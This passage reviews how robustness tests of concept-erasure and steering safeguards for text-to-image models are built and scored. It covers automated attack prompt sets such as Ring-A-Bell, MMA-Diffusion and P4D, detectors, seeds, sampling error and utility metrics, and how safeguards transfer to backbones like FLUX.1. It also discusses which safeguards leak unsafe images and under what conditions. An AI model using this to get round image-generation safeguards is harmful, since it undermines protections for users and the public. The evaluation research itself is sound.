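Erasing more concepts can also degrade the model. Erasing 100 artists with UCE changed overall image quality little, raising FID from 14.49 to 15.09, but at 500 artists FID reached 72.40 and the images no longer matched their prompts well. Damage appears after far fewer erasures when the erased concepts resemble ones the model should keep. Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested whether the model could still draw other breeds, counting the original model's accuracy as 100%. MACE cut accuracy to 0.4%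 on the erased breeds but also to 1.5% on the others. UCE left 3.6% and 10.2%, respectively, while SLD left 70% and 64.5%. Shi and colleagues' own method struck a much better balance, at 26.8% and 91.9%, though it erased the target breeds less completely than MACE or UCE.

A low attack success rate can mean that a method removed the concept or that it ruined the images. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied linear activation transport to Infinity without a gate, the attack success rate fell to 0.00%, but the CLIP score on harmless prompts also fell, from 0.33 to 0.07, because the model was producing little more than noise. The attack success rate was low because a detector finds nothing unsafe in noise.

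## How a robustness test is built and scored

Three research groups used UCE, which rewrites a model's cross-attention matrices, to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring it back with prompts from an automated attack called Ring-A-Bell. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found that UCE made almost no difference, with explicit nudity in 49.4% of pictures, compared with 50.6% from the unprotected model. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured a fall from 98.13% to 21.50%, and *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a fall from 70.5% to 8.4%.

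It is possible that none of the groups made a mistake. To test a safeguard, researchers have to choose a concept, a backbone, a set of prompts, the number of pictures per prompt, a detector, a detection threshold, and a measure of utility, which is how well the model still makes good, faithful pictures for harmless prompts. These groups used the same concept and backbone but different versions of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and different detectors, and they may have set up UCE differently.

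### The common prompt sets

Many tests reuse published prompts. Apart from I2P, the well-known lists come from automated attacks. These lists are fixed prompt sets, because their makers ran each attack once and other researchers reuse the resulting prompts against every new safeguard.

| Prompt set | Number of prompts | Origin | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703, each with a random seed | Users' prompts from an online gallery | Sexual content, violence, self-harm, shocking content, illegal activity, harassment, hate |
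| Ring-A-Bell | 79, 95 or 107 | Search on the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1 | Nudity |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | Search on the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1 | Nudity |
| P4D | 121, 151 or 272 | Search on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and protected copies of it | Nudity |

Two of the prompt sets, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, vary in size because papers use different lists under the same name. Kil and colleagues used 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell and 151 from P4D. The percentages that Farashah and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fit lists of 107 and 272 prompts (98.13% is 105 out of 107), but their percentages for newer backbones fit lists of 79 and 121. Xiang and colleagues' Ring-A-Bell results fit a list of 95.

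All three attack sets, in the versions these papers use, cover only nudity, and results for nudity are a poor guide to other concepts. When Kil and colleagues tested their own steering method on 60 I2P prompts from each category, the share of acceptable pictures rose from 68.3% to 98.3% for sexual content, but only from 31.7% to 46.7% for illegal activity.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) took the concepts for *M-ErasureBench* from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They generated 150 pictures per class with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using five simple prompt templates and 30 seeds for each. They then ran Ring-A-Bell's search on the same templates and scored the pictures with a general object detector.

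### The unprotected baseline

An attack success rate means little without the unprotected baseline, the rate at which the same prompts produce the concept in the same model without the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard leaves nudity in 10 of 200 pictures (5%) on both an old backbone and a new one. If the old backbone produced nudity in 160 pictures (80%) without the safeguard, the safeguard removed 94% of it. If the new backbone produced it in only 14 (7%), the safeguard removed 29%, and a difference of four pictures could easily be luck. The new backbone's 5% is low mainly because most of the prompts don't produce nudity there even without the safeguard.

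Baselines do vary this much between real backbones. Farashah and colleagues measured the following rates with NudeNet, a nudity detector, and no safeguard:

| Unprotected model | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 43.30% | 37.97% | 47.11% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.90% | 72.15% | 58.68% |

A safeguard on Stable Diffusion 3.5 therefore has about half as much nudity to remove, or less. The MMA-Diffusion column gives the fairest comparison because its figures are consistent with every model being tested on the same 1,000 prompts. In the other two columns, part of the difference may come from the use of different prompt lists.

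A baseline also helps explain why a rate goes up. Weng and colleagues found that unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested object in 96.1% of pictures made from ordinary prompts and 95.0% of those made from adversarial ones. After erasure with ESD, the figures were 26.5% and 66.7%. The adversarial wording did not make the object more likely in the original model, so the increase must come from a weakness in the erasure.

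### Detectors and their errors

Few researchers check every picture by eye, so they usually use an automatic detector to identify the ones that contain the concept. NudeNet, the usual choice for nudity, locates body parts and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Q16, which builds on CLIP, classifies a whole picture as inappropriate or not. Other detectors are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and return an answer. Some of these, such as ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, are trained to recognise unsafe content, but some researchers give a general vision-language model their own instructions instead.

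NudeNet raises many false alarms. Farashah and colleagues looked at pictures from a protected FLUX.1-dev that NudeNet had counted as successful attacks, and found clothed people with bare shoulders, midriffs or upper chests. On the same set of pictures, made by the unprotected model from MMA-Diffusion prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.90% and LlavaGuard flagged 11.50%. The researchers suggest that FLUX.1-dev's higher resolution and more realistic skin may set off NudeNet more often. If so, NudeNet's error rate changes with the backbone, and differences in scores between backbones partly reflect detector error.

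Xiang and colleagues found an even larger disagreement between detectors. In one attack on their own erasure method, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases. They replaced it with a rule that combines NudeNet's confidence with LlavaGuard's answers to two questions, and this rule flagged none. NudeNet's false alarms included blurred areas, male torsos, armour and puppets. On ordinary prompts for nudity, the new rule also lowered the flagged rate for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 94.1% to 35.6%.

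The new rule also has weaknesses. Xiang and colleagues chose its thresholds using 83 labelled pictures and measured its accuracy on the same 83, so it will probably do worse on new ones. Even on those, it missed 4 of the 19 pictures that showed nudity. It also counts strong blur as successful suppression, which is reasonable but convenient for them, since their method sometimes produces that kind of blur. Their method tied for first place in resisting the attack under the new rule, but three rival methods did better than theirs when scored with NudeNet.

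Comparisons with human judgement are more reassuring, though agreement varies by concept. Kil and colleagues compared labels from 20 people with those from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. The human and model labels agreed on 82.6% of 328 pictures, ranging from 70.0% for harassment to 93.0% for sexual content. In a much larger check, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, had people assess 2,000 pictures from each of ten methods and report that the human results closely matched the automatic ones. They also used different detectors for training (NudeNet) and scoring (Open-NSFW2). If researchers use the same detector for both, training may simply produce pictures that this detector misses.

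Chrabąszcz and colleagues relied on ShieldGemma alone to score images and list the lack of human annotation as a limitation. ShieldGemma flagged only about a third of the pictures their unprotected models made from deliberately unsafe prompts. Without human labels, readers can't tell how often the models failed to draw the unsafe content and how often ShieldGemma missed it.

Detectors for other concepts make similar errors. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a celebrity detector identified eight attack pictures as Taylor Swift, but the researchers judged that none looked like her. They reported no success rates for the tench, a fish, because the classifier also applied that label to other fish and to fishing scenes. For artistic style, they counted a picture as a Van Gogh only if that was the classifier's top answer, whereas *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain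 Functional Localization* (2026) accepted a place among the top ten.

### Broad and narrow definitions of nudity

Researchers who use NudeNet must also decide which body parts count and how confident the detector has to be. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies, with a confidence threshold of 0.6. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only female breasts, male or female genitals, and the anus, with a threshold of 0.7.

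The choice between a broad and a narrow count can reverse a ranking. *ScaleErasure* (2026) lists NudeNet's detections by body part for images generated from I2P prompts by a model that, like Infinity, builds pictures from coarse to fine. In the table below, the broad count includes all nine body parts, and the narrow count includes only the four in the narrow definition.

| Method | Broad count | Narrow count |
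|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 1,042 | 286 |
| SLD, Medium | 744 | 186 |
| UCE | 646 | 326 |
| ESD-u | 296 | 79 |
| *ScaleErasure* | 182 | 36 |

By the broad count, UCE removed 38% of the detections and SLD removed 29%. By the narrow count, SLD removed 35%, while UCE increased detections by 14%. Nearly half of the unprotected model's detections were armpits, and UCE cut those from 485 to 104, but detections of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303. Someone who saw only the broad count would conclude that UCE had reduced nudity.

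Two tests can use the same detector and threshold and still get different results. Farashah and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both ran NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 on pictures that unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from MMA-Diffusion prompts, but the first group measured 93.20% and the second 70.9%. The difference may come from the body parts they counted, the seeds or the generation settings.

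### Random seeds

A seed is a number that determines the random noise a picture starts from. With the same prompt and settings, a different seed gives a different picture, so a safeguard can block a concept with one seed and let it through with another.

Komaei Koma and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to measure how often prompts that produce no nudity with one seed produce it with others. They made one picture from each of 200 nudity prompts, using a fixed seed, and excluded the prompts that produced nudity. They then ran the remaining prompts with 20 other seeds. Nudity appeared in 31% of these pictures with SAFREE, 25% with UCE, 22% with MACE and 7% with ESD.

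One seed per prompt was enough to estimate the average failure rate. Across all 200 prompts, ESD failed on 14.0% of pictures with the fixed seed and 12.75% with 20 seeds. But a single seed cannot establish that a particular prompt is safe. If every prompt that passed had a 7% chance of producing nudity on each new attempt, a user who tried 20 seeds would get at least one nude picture about 77% of the time (1 − 0.93²⁰). The true figure is lower because real prompts differ in their chances, but it would still be well above 7%.

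A test must therefore specify whether it counts pictures or prompts. If a prompt produces the concept with one seed in five, it scores 20% when every picture counts separately. If a researcher makes five pictures and counts the prompt as a success when any of them shows the concept, the expected score is 67%.

Seeds matter even more for attack prompts. A search that always starts from the same noise can find wording that works only with that noise. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that prompts tuned to one seed almost always failed with others. Such a prompt proves that the model can still produce one particular picture of the concept, but a prompt that works with many seeds is stronger evidence because the wording itself must be bringing the concept back. The difference also matters in practice because people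 who download a model can choose the seed, while users of a hosted service often cannot.

### Sampling error

A test on a few hundred pictures gives only a rough estimate of the true rate of unsafe pictures. Chrabąszcz and colleagues kept 230 unsafe prompts for testing. On Z-Image, their method, Conditioned Activation Transport, left 16 pictures unsafe (6.96%), compared with 22 (9.57%) for a gated version of activation addition.

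A standard way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p among n pictures, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, which runs from about 4% to 11% for 16 out of 230 and from about 6% to 14% for 22 out of 230. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. A study that used separate prompts for each method would need about 1,700 pictures per method to detect a real gap of this size four times out of five.

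The test used the same 230 prompts for both methods, so comparing the results prompt by prompt would be more sensitive. Even then, the gap of six pictures would be significant at the usual 5% level only if every prompt that failed with Conditioned Activation Transport also failed with activation addition. If there were even one exception, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance would rise from 3% to 7%.

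Pictures made from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so each extra one adds less information than an independent result would. Komaei Koma and colleagues scored 4,000 pictures per method, made from 200 prompts. Treating these as 4,000 independent results would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

### CLIP score and FID

The usual measures of utility are the CLIP score and FID, which researchers typically calculate on pictures made from the captions in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for a picture and its caption:

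CLIP score = (v_image · v_text) / (‖v_image‖ ‖v_text‖)

Good matches usually have CLIP scores of only about 0.25 to 0.35, which some papers multiply by 100. Scores also depend on the CLIP version, which may be why Xiang and colleagues report 26.6 for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 while Farashah and colleagues report 31.45.

FID compares two whole sets of pictures. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and each set is then reduced to the features' mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

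FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 3 and 5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, it is 4 + 1 = 5.

FID values from different papers are rarely comparable. Small samples inflate them. For example, the model that Farashah and colleagues trained scored 13.96 on 5,000 captions and 46.50 on 1,000. FID also depends on the reference images. ESD scored 4.91 when Kil and colleagues compared each protected model's pictures with those of the unprotected model. In the results of Xiang and colleagues, ESD scored 13.6 and the unprotected model scored 14.0.

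Because FID doesn't use the captions, it can improve while the model gets worse at following prompts. When Xiang and colleagues tested a model after MACE had erased Van Gogh's style, its FID was 12.4, better than the original model's 14.0, but its CLIP score had dropped from 26.6 to 23.5. Both measures can also miss damage to concepts related to the erased one, since few COCO captions mention them. Komaei Koma and colleagues therefore calculated the CLIP score on neutral versions of unsafe prompts, such as "a person" instead of "a nude person".

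### Ruined pictures that count as safe

To avoid counting ruined pictures as successes, Kil and colleagues gave their judge four possible answers: safe, partial, full and not relevant. The last covers pictures whose intended subject is no longer recognisable. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, RECE, another weight-editing method, produced no pictures with full nudity, but 45.6% of its pictures were not relevant, compared with 3.8% from the unprotected model. RECE's FID on COCO captions was 10.33, slightly better than UCE's 11.45, so testing only harmless prompts would not have revealed the problem.

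In other cases, the damage does show up on harmless prompts. In the tests by Farashah and colleagues, an erasure method called SalUn had an average attack success rate of 4.03%, but its FID was 36.44. The four other methods with rates below 5% all had FIDs of about 14. Farashah and colleagues also found that some methods for erasing celebrities succeeded partly by producing pictures with no face, in which a celebrity detector has nothing to recognise.

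### What a sound test reports

- The exact list of prompts, and whether the attack searched for them on the protected model or on an older one.
- The unprotected baseline for the same prompts, backbone, seeds and detector.
- The number of seeds per prompt, and whether a success means one picture or one prompt.
- The detector, the labels and threshold that count as a detection, and its agreement with human judges on pictures from each method.
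- Raw counts and confidence intervals for every rate.
- CLIP score and FID, with the version of CLIP, the number of pictures and the reference set.
- The share of pictures from unsafe prompts that are ruined or no longer show the intended subject.

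## Moving a safeguard to a different architecture

A claim that a safeguard generalises across architectures can mean three things. The weakest is refitting, where the method works on a new backbone after someone records new activations, computes a new steering vector and chooses new settings. A stronger claim is that the old settings, such as the layers to steer and the strength, work on the new backbone unchanged. The strongest is reuse, where a part edited for one model, such as its text encoder, works in another model without retraining.

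For every new model, refitting a safeguard requires a set of unsafe prompts, access to the model's internals, a reliable detector and enough computing time to try many settings. If settings carried over unchanged, the developer could skip most of the trial and error. Studies of steering mostly test refitting, but some report results for enough settings to show whether the same ones would have worked on both backbones.

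### Paired prompts

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested refitting on two very different backbones, Z-Image and Infinity. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport, starts from SafeSteerDataset, a collection of 2,300 prompt pairs. The pairs cover six categories (sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images), split into 23 subcategories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ten themes for each subcategory and ten prompt pairs for each theme.

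Each pair of safe and unsafe prompts describes roughly the same scene. In one pair, the safe prompt describes someone growing lettuce hydroponically in a kitchen, and the unsafe prompt describes someone growing marijuana the same way in a hidden room. The similarity matters because a steering method learns whatever separates the safe prompts from the unsafe ones. If most unsafe prompts described streets and most safe ones described beaches, the method would learn to turn streets into beaches.

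To keep the pairs close, the researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the two prompts, as measured by a separate text model. This filter seems to have done little, since they report the same total, 2,300, before and after filtering, and one of their published examples has a similarity of 0.684.

Some of the unsafe prompts are also mild. One, from the humiliation category, describes someone absorbed in their phone walking into a glass door. Prompts like this may partly explain why ShieldGemma flagged so few pictures from the unprotected models.

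### A learned map and a gate

At each steered layer, the method averages the activations of all the tokens into one vector, z̄, and uses it to decide how to shift every token's activation z:

z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

T is a learned map from unsafe activations to safe ones, α is the strength, and C is the gate, which is 1 (open) or 0 (closed). Suppose the average is (5, 2), T maps it to (2, 3), and α is 0.5. Every token then moves by half of (−3, 1), or (−1.5, 0.5), if the gate is open, and stays the same if it is closed. Averaging reduces the computation needed, but an unsafe detail in one corner of the picture may hardly affect the average, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues list as a limitation.

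The map adds the output of a small neural network to its input. The network's last layer starts at zero, so before training the map leaves every activation alone. Training then minimises

‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + λ‖z_s − T(z_s)‖

where z_u and z_s are the activations for the unsafe and safe prompts in a pair. The first term teaches the map to carry an unsafe activation to its safe partner, and the second teaches it not to move activations that are already safe. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

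A learned map can move different activations in different directions, while activation addition moves them all in the same direction. In one simulation, two clusters of points had to move inwards and two had to move outwards. A single shift left them scattered, while the learned map moved each cluster to its target.

The researchers compared three gates. A box gate, which they took from earlier work, opens when the activation falls within the usual range of the unsafe examples in every dimension. A second design fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group and opens when the activation more probably belongs to the unsafe one. The ellipsoid gate opens when the activation is close enough to the unsafe average μ_u, using a distance that allows for the shape of the group:

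D² = (z̄ − μ_u)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z̄ − μ_u)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the unsafe activations. Suppose the activations have a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. A point three units to the right of their mean then has D² = 9/9 = 1, while a point three units above it has D² = 9/1 = 9. With a threshold of 6, which covers about 95% of a two-dimensional normal distribution, the gate opens only for the point on the right.

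### Results on Z-Image and Infinity

Chrabąszcz and colleagues published results for every combination of gate and strength, so we can look up how the best setting for one backbone performed on the other. The table shows this for Conditioned Activation Transport (with λ = 0.5) and for activation addition. The percentages are the share of pictures that ShieldGemma flagged as unsafe, and the CLIP scores come from harmless prompts.

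| Method | Setting | Z-Image: unsafe | Z-Image: CLIP score | Infinity: unsafe | Infinity: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 33.91% | 0.35 | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| Conditioned Activation Transport | Best for Z-Image: no gate, strength 1 | 6.96% | 0.33 | 0.00% | 0.08 |
| Conditioned Activation Transport | Best for Infinity: box gate, strength 0.5 | 20.87% | 0.33 | 4.78% | 0.32 |
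| Activation addition | Best for Z-Image: box gate, strength 1 | 9.57% | 0.34 | 23.04% | 0.29 |
| Activation addition | Best for Infinity: no gate, strength 0.5 | 22.17% | 0.34 | 12.17% | 0.32 |

When refitted to each backbone with its own settings, Conditioned Activation Transport removed about four fifths of the unsafe pictures on Z-Image and 85% on Infinity, with little damage to harmless ones. The settings did not transfer between backbones: the best setting for Z-Image ruined Infinity's pictures (CLIP score 0.08), and the best setting for Infinity left three times as many unsafe pictures on Z-Image as Z-Image's own best setting did. Activation addition also needed different settings on the two backbones, so the problem isn't limited to Conditioned Activation Transport's learned map.

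The choice of gate transferred least well between architectures. Conditioned Activation Transport worked best with no gate on Z-Image and with the older box gate on Infinity, so neither of the best settings used a gate that the researchers designed. On Z-Image, their ellipsoid gate seems never to have opened, since the rate of unsafe pictures was 34.78% with every steering method at every strength, and the results for each category were also identical. The same gate design opened on Infinity, where combining it with the learned map reduced unsafe pictures to 10.00%, with a CLIP score of 0.30.

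The result for Infinity also looks fragile because it changes sharply with λ. With the box gate and λ = 0.5, the rate was between 4.78% and 5.65% at all four strengths, but with λ at 0.25 or 0.75 it was between 21.30% and 31.30%. Neighbouring values of λ would normally give similar results, so someone should retrain the map a few times before relying on the 4.78%. The researchers also appear to have used the same 230 test prompts to choose among 48 combinations of gate, λ and strength and to score the winner, which tends to make the winner look better than it would on new prompts.

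Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that robust safety requires steering both the text and the image parts of a model. Their evidence comes from Infinity, where steering only the text left 30.43% of pictures unsafe, steering only the image part left 33.04%, and steering both left 4.78%. On Z-Image, however, steering both parts worked less well than steering only the text. Steering only the text left 5 of 230 pictures unsafe (2.17%), while steering both left 16, with almost the same CLIP scores (0.32 and 0.33). Steering only the image part of Z-Image did not help, leaving 35.65% unsafe.

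The advantage of the learned map also varied between models when training and testing used only sexual content. Without steering, 41.46% of each model's pictures were unsafe. On Z-Image, Conditioned Activation Transport reduced this to 4.68% and kept the CLIP score at 0.33. On Infinity, it reduced the unsafe share to 9.76%, but the CLIP score fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Activation addition reduced the unsafe share on Infinity to 19.51% without lowering the CLIP score. Most of these percentages fit a test set of only 41 prompts, so the difference between the two methods on Infinity is about four unsafe pictures.

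All of these tests used plain requests from the same source as the training pairs. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested no adversarial prompts, so their results don't show whether a refitted safeguard still resists attacks.

### One steering vector for eight blocks

Li and colleagues designed their steering method for a narrower family, transformers with joint attention, and tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium and FLUX.1-dev. To find which part of Stable Diffusion 3.5 determines what a picture shows, they first added random noise to the output of one of its 24 transformer blocks at a time. Noise in an early block made the picture unrecognisable, while noise in a late block changed only small details. Noise in a middle block changed the subject, such as a celebrity's face or the swirls in a starry sky. Attention maps agreed with this result, since the tokens for "Taylor Swift" attended strongly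 to her face only in the middle blocks.

They therefore took their steering vector from block 10, halfway through the denoising process. The recipe uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the concept, such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and the same phrase with an unnamed woman. For each pair, they added up the vectors of the text tokens that differ and subtracted the unsafe sum from the safe one. The steering vector is the average of these differences, rescaled to a fixed length:

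v = l · v̄ / ‖v̄‖

Here v̄ is the average difference and l is the steering strength, set to 70 for celebrities and 40 for art styles. The method uses only text tokens because it is hard to tell which of the thousands of image tokens carry the concept, while the relevant text tokens are known from the prompt.

Adding the vector only to the block it came from barely changes the picture, because the other blocks rebuild the original subject. Li and colleagues compared different places to add it, using a celebrity detector that gave a score of 0.602 without suppression. Adding the vector to several middle blocks lowered the score only to 0.547, and adding it to several late blocks raised the score to 0.647. Adding it to several early blocks lowered the score to 0.322 but distorted the pictures. Adding it to all text tokens in blocks 3 to 10 lowered the score to 0.020, while a measure of visual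 appeal fell only slightly, from 5.621 to 5.522.

Li and colleagues use the same vector at every denoising step. They argue that this works because rectified flow follows a nearly straight path, so the direction that leads away from a concept halfway along is still about right at the start and the end. They also tried computing a separate vector for each of the first ten blocks, but this did slightly worse (0.029) and took more computation.

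Li and colleagues got their best results by steering blocks 3 to 10 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, all in the first half of the network, and found the second half almost useless for steering. This conflicts with the choice of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who steered only the second half of each network. The methods also differ in other ways, including which tokens they shift, so the backbone may not fully explain the conflict. Still, a developer can't assume that a depth that works well in one network will work well in another. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks, and all the tests of block position were on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

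### Old safeguards on FLUX.1

Li and colleagues ran older methods, SLD and negative prompts, on both backbones, so this comparison is the most useful part of their experiment for judging architectures. For each concept, they used 100 prompts written by GPT-4o. They scored faces with a celebrity detector and nudity with NudeNet, and lower scores mean less of the concept.

| Method | Celebrities, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Celebrities, FLUX.1-dev | Nudity, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Nudity, FLUX.1-dev |
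|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.602 | 0.613 | 0.739 | 0.359 |
| Negative prompt | 0.034 | 0.532 | 0.296 | 0.364 |
| SLD | 0.029 | 0.433 | 0.526 | 0.268 |
| Semantic steering (Li and colleagues) | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.220 | 0.023 |

The two models drew celebrities about equally often without a safeguard, so the comparison for celebrities is unusually clean. SLD removed 95% of the detections on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 29% on FLUX.1-dev. A second detector, a general vision-language model, gave a similar result with SLD: 0.022 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.398 on FLUX.1-dev.

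For nudity, SLD was weak on both backbones, removing 29% of it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 25% on FLUX.1-dev. Its nudity score is much lower on FLUX.1-dev only because the unprotected model generated less nudity. Negative prompts removed 60% of the nudity on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and none on FLUX.1-dev. Moving from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX.1-dev therefore weakened negative prompts for both nudity and celebrities, but weakened SLD only for celebrities.

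Li and colleagues attribute the failure of older methods to several features of the newer models, including concepts embedded deep in the network and the sentence-level vectors of T5. Their own results count against that as a full explanation. SLD and negative prompts removed nearly all the celebrities on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also has T5, joint attention and rectified flow. The two methods' weaker performance on FLUX.1-dev must therefore come from some difference between the backbones.

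Guidance distillation is the most obvious possible obstacle to moving a safeguard to a different architecture. Rectified flow alone poses no difficulty for negative prompts. The formula in *VSF* (2025) is the same as for noise-predicting models, except that it combines velocities instead of noise estimates. But it needs two predictions, and the distilled FLUX.1-dev normally makes one, with the guidance scale as an extra input, according to *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025). Many methods therefore can't be applied, according to *Reflective Flow Sampling Enhancement* (2026), because they work by adjusting the balance between the two predictions.

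A developer can run FLUX.1-dev a second time with a negative prompt, but both predictions already include guidance. Negative prompting and SLD were not designed to subtract one such prediction from the other, and the right scale for doing so is unknown.

There are two other possible explanations. One is that FLUX.1-dev is much larger. The other is that it uses CLIP only for a summary of the whole prompt, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 also feeds CLIP's word-level vectors into joint attention. A celebrity's name may be easier to cancel when it arrives through CLIP. Running the same baselines on an undistilled model with FLUX.1's architecture would distinguish between these explanations.

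Methods that change weights face a different obstacle. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++* that ESD, UCE and MACE mainly target cross-attention layers, which FLUX.1 lacks. They report that versions adapted to FLUX.1 remove a concept only partly. Their own method changes which weights are edited but keeps ESD's training target, with velocity in place of noise. It trains a small LoRA module and penalizes attention from the image to the concept's tokens.

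Li and colleagues also ran versions of ESD and UCE on FLUX.1-dev. ESD lowered the celebrity score from 0.613 to 0.059 and UCE lowered it to 0.117, both much larger reductions than SLD achieved. The nudity score fell less, from 0.359 without suppression to 0.239 with ESD and 0.167 with UCE.

### Conflicting results for SLD

Another group, Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), found in *DSS* that SLD works well on FLUX.1. They used it as a baseline on FLUX.1-schnell, where it reduced nudity from 64.4% to 12.8%. Their own method, Dynamic Semantic Steering, moves a model's features towards nearby harmless prompts when a gate detects the concept.

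| | Li and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-schnell |
| Prompts for nudity | Written by GPT-4o | Users' prompts from I2P, after screening |
| Detector | NudeNet | Q16 |
| Without suppression | 0.359 | 64.4% |
| With SLD | 0.268 | 12.8% |
| Share removed | 25% | 80% |

The first difference is the model variant, which on its own would suggest the opposite result. FLUX.1-schnell finishes a picture before SLD's recommended delay is over, so SLD with that delay would do nothing. Gong and colleagues must have shortened or removed the delay, and SLD would then act from the first step, while the layout is still forming. Steering that early can remove more of the concept, but it may also change the rest of the picture.

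The strength setting may matter just as much. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SLD's weakest published setting left three times as many inappropriate pictures as its strongest. Gong and colleagues write that they followed the official configurations for every method they compared, but SLD has four, and they could have used any of them.

The detectors also measure different things. When SLD adds a bikini, Q16, which classifies the picture as a whole, may pass it, while NudeNet may still flag the exposed skin. NudeNet also raises false alarms on clothed people. If these made up many of the detections behind the 0.359, SLD could not have removed them, and its measured effect would look small.

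Finally, Gong and colleagues were more selective, using only prompts that reliably make the original model produce the concept. For unsafe content, they required a Q16 score above 0.8 and counted suppression as successful if the score then fell below 0.5. This screening removes borderline prompts, where there is little to suppress. It may also favour prompts with such explicit requests for nudity that SLD's comparison with an unsafe description easily detects them.

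Any of these differences may contribute to the gap, and together they could easily explain it. Comparing each group's FLUX.1 results with its own results on another backbone is more informative. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gong and colleagues found that SLD removed 74% of sexual content, 78% of Van Gogh's style and 5% of cats. On FLUX.1-schnell, it removed 80% of nudity, 76% of Van Gogh's style and 10% of cats. In these tests, SLD worked about as well on FLUX.1 as on the backbone it was designed for, and its effectiveness depended far more on the concept than on the architecture.

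Li and colleagues found that the choice of backbone made a large difference for celebrities, a concept that Gong and colleagues did not test on FLUX.1. For nudity, both groups found that moving SLD to FLUX.1 made little difference to the share it removed, but they disagree about how large that share is. Running SLD on both FLUX.1 variants with the same prompts and both detectors would settle most of the disagreement.

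Dynamic Semantic Steering itself had to be refitted for FLUX.1, because its gate reads the middle of a U-Net and FLUX.1 doesn't have one. After Gong and colleagues found equivalent layers, the method left nudity in 7.2% of pictures on FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 0.0% for sexual content on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. They warn that someone may also have to select and check the layers for other new architectures.

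### Attack prompts on a new backbone

A safeguard on a new backbone also faces different attacks, because the published attack prompts came from searches on older models. How well these prompts still work seems to depend on the text encoder. Gong and colleagues found that, without any safeguard, the Ring-A-Bell prompts for sexual content succeeded in 97.0% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 92.0% on 2.1. For MMA-Diffusion, the rates were 93.6% and 84.4%. The two models have different encoders, CLIP and OpenCLIP, but both learned from images and captions, and wording found with one still works well on the other.

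On FLUX.1-dev, where T5 supplies the text tokens, the same kinds of prompts did much worse. Li and colleagues measured the following NudeNet scores:

| Prompts | No suppression | SLD | UCE | ESD | Semantic steering (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.435 | 0.495 | 0.415 | 0.127 | 0.057 |
| I2P | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.014 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.086 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
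| P4D | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.187 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

The plain prompts from GPT-4o scored 0.359 on the same unprotected model. An attacker would therefore have done better to ask directly than to use the prompts from MMA-Diffusion or P4D. (I2P is not an attack, and many of its prompts have nothing to do with nudity.)

FLUX.1-dev may draw less nudity than other models whatever the wording. On the plain prompts it produced about half as much as Stable Diffusion 3.5. But halving a rate of over 90% would still leave about 45%, far more than the 7.5% for MMA-Diffusion, so the MMA-Diffusion prompts are probably also less effective on FLUX.1-dev.

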